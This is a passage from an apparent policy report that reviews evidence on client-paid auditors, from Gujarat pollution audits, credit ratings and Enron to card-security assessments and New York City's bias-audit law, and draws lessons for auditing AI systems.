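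The defendants denied conspiring. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play" tester and the lawsuit baseless. AMTSO's supporters argued that a common standard made tests fairer and more transparent, because vendors could see how a laboratory had reached its rating and respond to mistakes. NSS also had its own interests, because it sold private tests to some of the vendors it rated.

A federal judge dismissed the complaint in August 2019. According to TechTarget, she found that NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market or that ESET and AMTSO had taken part in it. Symantec had not contested the conspiracy allegation at that stage. Koenig (2019) reports in *Symantec, Cyber Standards Org Delete Lab's Antitrust Suit* that the judge also thought the testing standard might have legitimate justifications. NSS filed a new version of the complaint in October, and the defendants again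 asked the court to dismiss it. NSS dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its response was due, according to Symantec's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2019). NSS Labs (2019) said it was dropping the case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, but the company closed in 2020.

CrowdStrike had already settled its own dispute with NSS. In the settlement, NSS withdrew the test results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised. Vendors therefore had at least one good reason to want better testing rules. But the court never heard evidence on whether they had also used the rules to punish a critic, so the case neither proves nor disproves capture.

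AI developers could apply the same kind of pressure more easily. An antivirus laboratory can often buy a copy of the product, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. If the leading developers agreed to give access only to evaluators who followed a particular standard, evaluators would have to follow it to work on those developers' unreleased models, even if no government adopted it.

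### Paid assessors for American defence contractors

The US defence department created a much larger market for assessors. It had required contractors to protect sensitive information but mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the rules. The department then designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require companies to have a certificate to win certain contracts.

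The department left accreditation of the assessors to a new non-profit, now called the Cyber AB. Industry volunteers set it up in January 2020, and critics soon complained that board members could have ties to companies that would sell assessments or advice. That September, the body advertised sponsorship packages on its website for up to $500,000. Because it was going to decide which companies could enter the market, it appeared to be selling them favour. The body withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another director left the board.

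No evidence emerged that a sponsor had bought accreditation, and the offer was public, which makes a secret bargain less likely. The body also needed money, because the department had given it a large job without paying for it. Combining public authority with private fundraising was predictably going to cause trouble, and any state that licenses IVOs on a small budget could have the same problem.

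The first version of CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program, would have required every contractor it covered to get an outside assessment. After complaints about the cost, the department announced a simpler version in November 2021 that let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. Assessors lost most of their potential customers, but they still have a large market. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment.

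The rule also deals with several of the early conflicts. It requires the Cyber AB to have ethics and conflict-of-interest policies, and assessment firms to become accredited under an international standard for inspection bodies. Anyone who helps a contractor prepare must wait three years before taking part in its assessment. By comparison, California's AB 1405 bans auditors from checking controls they helped design but sets no such waiting period for other advice.

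The department began putting CMMC requirements into contracts in November 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. Under its schedule, outside certification would begin to apply more widely on 10 November 2026. Contractors choose and pay their own assessors, and a contractor that fails can't win contracts that require a certificate, so both the contractor and the assessor have a reason to want a pass.

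## Whether auditors paid by their clients report bad news

Critics expect assessors, such as those who certify defence contractors, to be lenient with the clients who pay them, but leniency is hard to prove because outsiders seldom know what an honest assessor would have found. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat by having a second team measure the same pollution that auditors had measured. They also changed the audit rules for half the factories to see whether the auditors became more honest.

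### How pollution auditors in Gujarat behaved

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and waste water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

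Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Given that gap, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

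1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

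The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise measurements at a sample of those plants, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
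| Engineers' soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of soot and dust readings exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Some auditors had evidently invented readings low enough to pass but high enough to look believable.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one. So the improvement wasn't only due to replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The table also shows that the reform reduced false reporting but didn't end it.

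### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary.) In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes this as a 28% fall, but the original study did not measure it that way. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

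Water pollution accounted for most of the improvement, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. How the pollution board enforced the limits probably explains this, because honest audits gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on the result. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

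Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms, so the trial can't show how much any single one achieved. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depended on the others. Auditors who received higher fees but faced no checks could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. Checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to please the factories that might rehire them. A randomly assigned auditor still couldn't do the job if the fee was less than the cost of the measurements.

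The evidence on the bonuses is weaker. When they began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that they made auditors more accurate. But the bonuses began at all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was too weak a comparison, because anyone could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than auditors chosen by the polluters. He added that some Indian states already used random assignment for small engineering works. The result may have been predictable, but its size was not, and companies usually buy audits under the old arrangement. Pollution also fell in the trial, which more accurate reports alone would not have guaranteed.

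Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that prevents officials from choosing who audits whom. J-PAL says the new scheme has fixed fees but doesn't mention repeat measurements or bonuses. If the state left those out, the trial is weaker evidence that the scheme works.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random but leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties, so some companies may still be able to choose their auditor. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of powers.

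### Why credit ratings became too generous

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is their highest grade. They are useful for studying assessors who are paid by their clients, because anyone can later check the grades against actual defaults.

Investors paid for credit ratings until the early 1970s, when the rating agencies began charging the companies and banks whose debt they rated. According to *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, a 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P's ratings of corporate borrowers became more favourable after it made this change in 1974.

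Regulators made the problem worse by writing ratings into law. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated debt, and some funds could buy nothing else. An investor might therefore need a AAA rating even if it doubted the agency's judgement. The stories.finance commentary *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* argues that this combination let S&P "make money without being very good at analyzing credit risk".

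The consequences were worst for complicated products such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank created a CDO by pooling debts and dividing the income into layers, with the safest layer paid first. A larger AAA layer made the product more profitable to sell. By January 2008, only 12 companies in the world had a AAA rating, but about 64,000 complex financial products did.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading credit rating agency had often made the AAA layer larger than its main model supported. The products with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. This should not have happened if the adjustments had reflected better information, which can be a good reason to override a model.

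Other studies link leniency more directly to money. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2014) found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after accounting for many measures of risk. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

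Payment explains only part of the failure. The agencies also used models that underestimated how far American house prices could fall in many places at once, and an independent agency could have made the same mistake. More competition might not have helped. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its established rivals' ratings became more favourable and less informative. This raises doubts about Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which rely on governments to stop private regulators from competing on leniency.

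Reformers mostly left the payment system in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to be paid before giving a rating, so their fees no longer depended on an issuer liking the result. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated, and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Congress considered having a public board assign agencies to complex products, but only ordered a study.

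According to stories.finance, the rules meant to improve credit ratings between 2006 and 2010 failed, and one made shopping for ratings worse. It is more positive about changes that reduced the use of ratings in banks' and insurers' capital rules, because issuers then had less reason to pay for inflated grades. That is one commentator's judgement, but reducing the use of ratings doesn't require making the agencies independent.

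### What changed after Enron

Financial auditors had more to lose from a bad audit than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, because investors could sue them for large sums. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, still approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997.

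In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Early in 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. After Enron complained about Carl Bass, a partner who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen removed him from advising on the account.

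Supporters of private assurance can point out that clients then abandoned Andersen, and that it stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its business. An auditor that sells a bad report can therefore be ruined, though here investors had lost billions before the clients left.

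The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of public companies from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act gave the job of hiring them to a committee of independent directors, which made it harder for managers to choose a friendly auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish misconduct. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recommended making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress left that out.

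Researchers disagree about how much the ban on consulting helped. A 2002 study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. Another 2002 study, by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Even without the consulting, Andersen would have had a strong reason to keep Enron as a client, since the audit alone brought in $25 million a year.

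The evidence for inspections is stronger. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that American inspectors could examine with auditors whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. These auditors were still paid by their clients, so outside checks can improve audits without changing who pays.

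Inspection hasn't made audits reliable, however. In 2023, the PCAOB's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits the staff reviewed. The accounts in these cases were not necessarily wrong. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones. Inspectors' findings matter less if nobody enforces the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* reports that the PCAOB and the SEC have brought far fewer cases under the Trump administration, and that some investors are themselves suing auditors.

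### Companies that passed a card-security check and were then hacked

Payment card security is a closer comparison with AI, because assessors judge software that attackers are trying to break. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Large merchants usually hire an approved assessor to check their compliance every year.

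In September 2013 the assessor Trustwave approved the retailer Target's card security, weeks before hackers installed software that stole customers' card data. Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* reports that Trustwave had approved at least six other companies that later suffered breaches. One was the payment processor Heartland, which hackers breached in 2008, about two months after Trustwave approved it. Trustwave was a very large assessor, so some of its clients would probably have suffered breaches even if its work was excellent. These cases can't show that Trustwave was careless without a comparison of breach rates between its clients and other assessors' clients.

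Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said that audits were "very much overvalued, and we overvalued our audits", according to American Banker's *PCI Security Process Under Microscope as Breaches Mount*. While investigating the breach, Heartland found more violations, such as employees storing card data on their own computers.

The card industry usually replies that a company can pass its assessment and then let its security lapse. Verizon, which investigates breaches, said that in ten years it had found no breached company that was compliant when it was breached. IT Business Edge's *Report Finds Companies Remain Lax with PCI Compliance* reports that Verizon also found, in the same report, that four out of five companies failed to comply. If compliance had no connection with breaches, there would be only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) that 20 breached companies would all be non-compliant.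 So coincidence is a poor explanation if Verizon examined many companies.

But investigators know that a break-in occurred and have evidence to follow, whereas the original assessor had to decide where to look. A single missing control makes a company non-compliant, so an investigator who searches long enough will often find one. The card companies also have a financial reason to want a finding of non-compliance. American Banker quoted an estimate that Target could face $3.6 billion in fines if it was found to have broken the standard.

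Under the card companies' rules, a breached company may not direct or control the investigator, who reports to the card companies on each of the 12 requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *Retailers Beware* (2019). A company can therefore pass with the assessor it hired and fail with the investigator a few months later. Its security may have got worse, the investigator may have looked harder, or the first assessor may have been lenient. Usually nobody can tell which without a second check at the time of the first. The Gujarat study was so informative because it included one.

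An honest assessor also has a lot of discretion. Vijayan (2015) quotes the analyst Avivah Litan as saying that "PCI is not black and white; it's gray" and that many decisions depend on the assessor's opinion. She also thought a company could follow the whole standard and still not be safe.

Courts have so far done little to hold these assessors accountable. Data Centre Solutions' *US banks take Trustwave and Target to court* reported that two banks sued both companies after the 2013 Target breach, but the banks soon dropped the case. Heartland's insurers later demanded $30 million from Trustwave. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* includes the company's reply that the claim was far too late and that its assessment was no guarantee against a breach. Cyware quotes Trustwave as saying that its contract with Heartland made this clear. If courts enforce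 contracts like that, assessors have less to fear from doing careless work.

### The accusations against Delve

Software companies often need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will buy from them. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. The accountant who signs either report must be independent and must choose the tests and reach the conclusions.

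Preparing for the examination is tedious, so companies often buy software that collects evidence and supplies standard policies. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to make this much faster. In March 2026 an anonymous customer, writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, accused the company of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions itself. The customer also accused it of supplying ready-made evidence of board meetings and other events that had never happened, and of relying on audit firms that approved reports without checking them.

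The accusations draw on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the accusers found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so it stands to benefit from a rival's troubles.

Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors issue the reports and that its own materials are templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on invented claims and selected screenshots, MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reports. Accorp, one of the audit firms DeepDelver named, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

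What happened next is less disputed. Delve left the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. It also said it would drop audit firms that did not meet its standards and offer free re-audits to all active customers, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. A company might take such steps to reassure nervous customers, so they do not amount to an admission. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called the claims allegations.

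Nearly identical drafts aren't conclusive, because small software companies use similar systems and auditors often work from templates. More revealing facts would be whether the auditors changed the drafts after seeing the evidence, and how often they found a control that had failed. DeepDelver says Delve told customers that nobody had ever failed.

DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. The company had also bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. If this is true, the company wanted a quick, cheap pass and knew it was getting one. The people deceived would have been the company's own clients, who relied on a report they had neither ordered nor paid for.

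Compliance software also creates a conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors didn't face. A vendor that recommends auditors to hundreds of customers can offer an audit firm far more repeat business than any one customer could. An auditor willing to upset a single customer may therefore still be afraid to upset the vendor. Rules that cover only payments between an auditor and its client would not address this conflict.

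### Evidence that certificates can help

Client-paid checks are sometimes useful. In 2005, Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than those without the certificate, even after accounting for the sites' earlier pollution and legal compliance. This is encouraging for AI because ISO 14001, which sets no limits on pollution itself, is a management standard like ISO/IEC 42001.

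Levine and Toffel's 2010 study of nearly 1,000 California companies found a more mixed result for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. Certified companies were more likely to survive and grew faster than similar uncertified companies. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Certification can therefore accompany business success without much reducing a particular harm, though worker safety isn't the main focus of ISO 9001.

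The British government reports that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic cybersecurity certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls, which include installing updates promptly and limiting who has administrator access, obviously improve security. But a company that seeks a certificate is probably more careful than one that doesn't, so some of the difference would exist anyway. The figure also reflects the effect of the controls themselves, which a company could adopt without an assessor.

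In a related study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more under the old system. This clearly wasn't enough to keep most auditors honest, but it suggests that some factories wanted a report that others would believe. An AI company could want the same if its customers or insurers examine its certificate closely.

None of these certification studies assigned certificates at random, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. They are also about a different question from the trial, which showed that auditors often lied to protect their clients. The certification studies suggest that preparing for an outside check can improve a company even if the check itself is weak.

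### How much of this applies to AI

Client-paid auditors are likely to face at least as much pressure in frontier AI as in these older markets. A Gujarat auditor that lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but only six companies signed the White House accord. An audit firm that loses one of them may lose a sixth of that market.

Credit ratings also show the risk of giving certificates legal value before anyone knows how accurate they are. Under Fathom's proposed presumption of compliance, developers would want the certificate for its protection in court, whether or not they learned anything useful about safety from it. The final version of California's SB 813 carries less of this risk because it has no such presumption.

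Inspections of auditors would be easier to adopt for AI than outcome measurements. A second team could check whether an AI auditor read the documents and ran the tests listed in its report. It could also repeat a standard test, such as measuring the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and compare the results. Illinois does not require either check.

But the engineers in Gujarat could measure how much pollution was coming out of a chimney, while nobody has an equivalent way to measure how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Repeating a test would catch an auditor that invented its results, but it wouldn't show that the test measured the danger. Paying bonuses for agreement could also discourage an auditor from trying a new method that might find something the others had missed.

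Researchers can judge credit ratings by later defaults, and they can at least count breaches at companies that passed a security check. Catastrophic AI failures are too rare for this kind of comparison, so an AI auditor could be too lenient for years without any visible consequence.

The older evidence applies better to common, countable harms. If an employer uses software to screen thousands of job applicants, an auditor can calculate how often it selects men and women. Someone else can repeat the calculation from the same records, so an auditor that invents the numbers is much easier to catch, though people may still disagree about which differences are unfair.

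## What New York City's bias-audit law measured

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission bias audits since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. The employer must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The law was the first to require bias audits of commercial software, so it provides an unusually long record of such a rule's effects.

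### Who wanted the law

Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in 2020. *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* (Maurer, 2020) reports that the first version would have required the makers of hiring software to provide a bias audit before selling a product. The final law moved the duty from the makers to employers. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) attributes the change mainly to the limits of the city's powers, since few of the makers were likely to be based in the city.

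Pymetrics, a New York start-up that assessed job candidates through online games, lobbied for the law. It had already paid for and published fairness audits, so it had little to lose from a law that made its rivals' customers buy them. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that the law favoured firms like Pymetrics. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, said the technology could "produce a lot of harms if there isn't more transparency". HireVue, which sells video interview software, also welcomed the bill.

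Civil-rights groups wanted a stronger bill. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, approved of auditing for bias but told O'Brien that the city had chosen "a very weak and vague standard", which could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. She also objected that the bill ignored disability and age. Her group complained that the bill did not cover software that sets pay or schedules, according to Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*. The council passed the bill 38 to 4 in November 2021. The Greater New York Chamber of Commerce said it was unlikely to burden employers.

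### How the city narrowed the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined that phrase in final rules adopted in April 2023. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

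The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives a manager's rating and an interview 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and applicants would hardly notice the difference. The law's definition also leaves out tools whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person set them in order to discriminate.

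*Auditing Work* analysed the 46 public comments the department received in January 2023. They included 13 from civil society groups, seven from developers of hiring systems, six from employment law firms and four from audit firms. Some of the civil society groups employed people who wrote the study. Vendors asked for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over the audits.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the city did |
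| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry commenters | Keep the "substantially assist" condition | Kept it and defined it strictly |
| Civil society groups | Remove the condition, so that employers could not declare themselves exempt | Kept it |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Cover disability and age | Left both out |
| A hiring platform | Let an internal team do the audit | Required an independent auditor |
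| Audit firms | Require an independent auditor | Required one |
| Holistic AI, an audit firm | Compare groups across the whole range of scores | Compared them only at the median |

The council had put "substantially assist" in the law, so the department could not delete the words, but it could have defined them more broadly. SHRM, the human resources association, reports that the bill initially covered most hiring tools and that its scope had already shrunk late in the drafting.

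The rules specify a number, but little about how to do an audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the software, or how to interpret the results.

### What the impact ratio shows

If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a tool selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women, the men's selection rate is 0.40 and the women's is 0.30. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that needs a closer look.

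Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a separate city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the local ones.

The impact ratio doesn't show whether a gap might be due to chance. In the example, the ratio is 0.75 whether there are 100 or 1,000 applicants of each sex, if the selection rates are the same. A tool whose selections were unrelated to sex would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven with 100 applicants of each sex, but almost never with 1,000.

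The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool works. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 if enough people applied, even though its choices would have nothing to do with who could do the job. A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unlawful either, because an employer may be able to justify how it selects people.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the department first proposed comparing each group's average score, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for Holistic AI, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither method reliably detects bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.0, which means no disparity, but an employer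 that interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

The required figures do not cover age, disability, pregnancy or religion. A video-interview tool could mark down every applicant with a speech impairment and still have a ratio of 1.0 for each sex and race. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for very small groups can vary widely by chance, but the applicants left out are often Indigenous.

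### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

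These figures don't mean that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, might email the notice to applicants, or might have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

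Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial reason to say that bias is common, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

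In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding a larger set of audits, 116 published up to November 2024. They found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because the reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each on average, so many audits can include a low ratio even when low ratios are rare.

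### How much the published numbers could hide

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Without those 50, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36/150 and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to about 1.43.

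By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules let an auditor use test data when an employer doesn't have enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores should produce an impact ratio close to 1, which means equal results across groups, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

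Employers that use the same product may also pool their data. This gives the auditor a bigger sample, but an employer can then publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some of the same underlying results for HireVue's tools. The rules may well allow that, but an applicant to JetBlue would want to know how JetBlue uses the tool, including the score it requires for an interview.

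The 16 people interviewed for *Auditing Work* described how much the process depended on the auditor's good faith. One auditor said it would be easy to pick data that gave "stellar results", but that the firm would never do it. Another auditor's client had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed half were women, because about half of Americans are. Software vendors had no duties under the law and often resisted handing over data that auditors needed.

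The interviewees also disagreed about how independent auditors had to be. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result. Some interviewees thought they could still advise the clients they audited, but others thought this would compromise the audit. Many of the interviewees were auditing companies they already worked with. Two said that helping clients with AI more broadly paid better than the audits, so the required audit was partly a way to win other business.

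### Enforcement and the changes in 2026

The department mostly waited for complaints. Applicants had little chance of making a good one because they couldn't tell whether an employer gave the software enough weight for the law to apply. *Auditing the Audits*, published in 2025, reported no known enforcement action.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, the second review found much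 more than the first. However, the 17 cases were only possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, is one of the most common auditors under the law and would gain customers if employers took that advice.

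The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and tells companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October, a week after a speech that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

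In *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the council ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. That law doesn't amend Local Law 144, so even if stricter enforcement produced more audits, they would still report the same ratio.

### Vendors, employers or poor drafting

Audit firms probably didn't make the law weak, since they would have sold more audits under a broader definition. They wanted audits to be independent and the city required this, but the council had already written that requirement into the law. Holistic AI lost the argument over how to compare scores, but it later wrote a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

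Pymetrics clearly wanted a law, but O'Brien doesn't report what wording it asked for, so we can't trace any particular clause to the company. Pymetrics stood to gain from a test it already knew it could pass, but it had less reason to want exemptions for rivals that had never been audited.

The evidence against hiring-software vendors as a group is stronger, because they asked in writing for a narrow definition and got one. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that both vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Those interviewees were mostly people whose business suffered from the result, and less written evidence supports their claim about employers. Gerchick and colleagues, drawing on *Auditing Work*, also link industry lobbying to the omission of disability, pregnancy and age. Officials might have chosen a narrow first law even without the lobbying.

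Other weaknesses look more like poor drafting. The city created no central register of audits, so an employer could post one where nobody would find it, or replace an old one without any record of the change. The law set no pass mark and didn't require employers to fix problems that an audit found. The council relied instead on applicants to read the figures and avoid employers with bad ones, but few people who need a job can be that selective. Illinois has taken a more direct approach and, since January 2026, has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain.

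The most likely explanation is a combination of lobbying and bad design. Vendors, and probably large employers, helped keep many tools outside the law. Employers that were covered risked little by ignoring it because enforcement was weak. Better enforcement could fix that, but the law still wouldn't cover an employer that gives the software exactly a third of the weight in a decision.

### What the law achieved

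Researchers can now study more than a hundred audits of commercial hiring tools, most of which would probably have stayed private without the law. Gerchick and colleagues could find the flaws, including the random scores, only because the audits were public.

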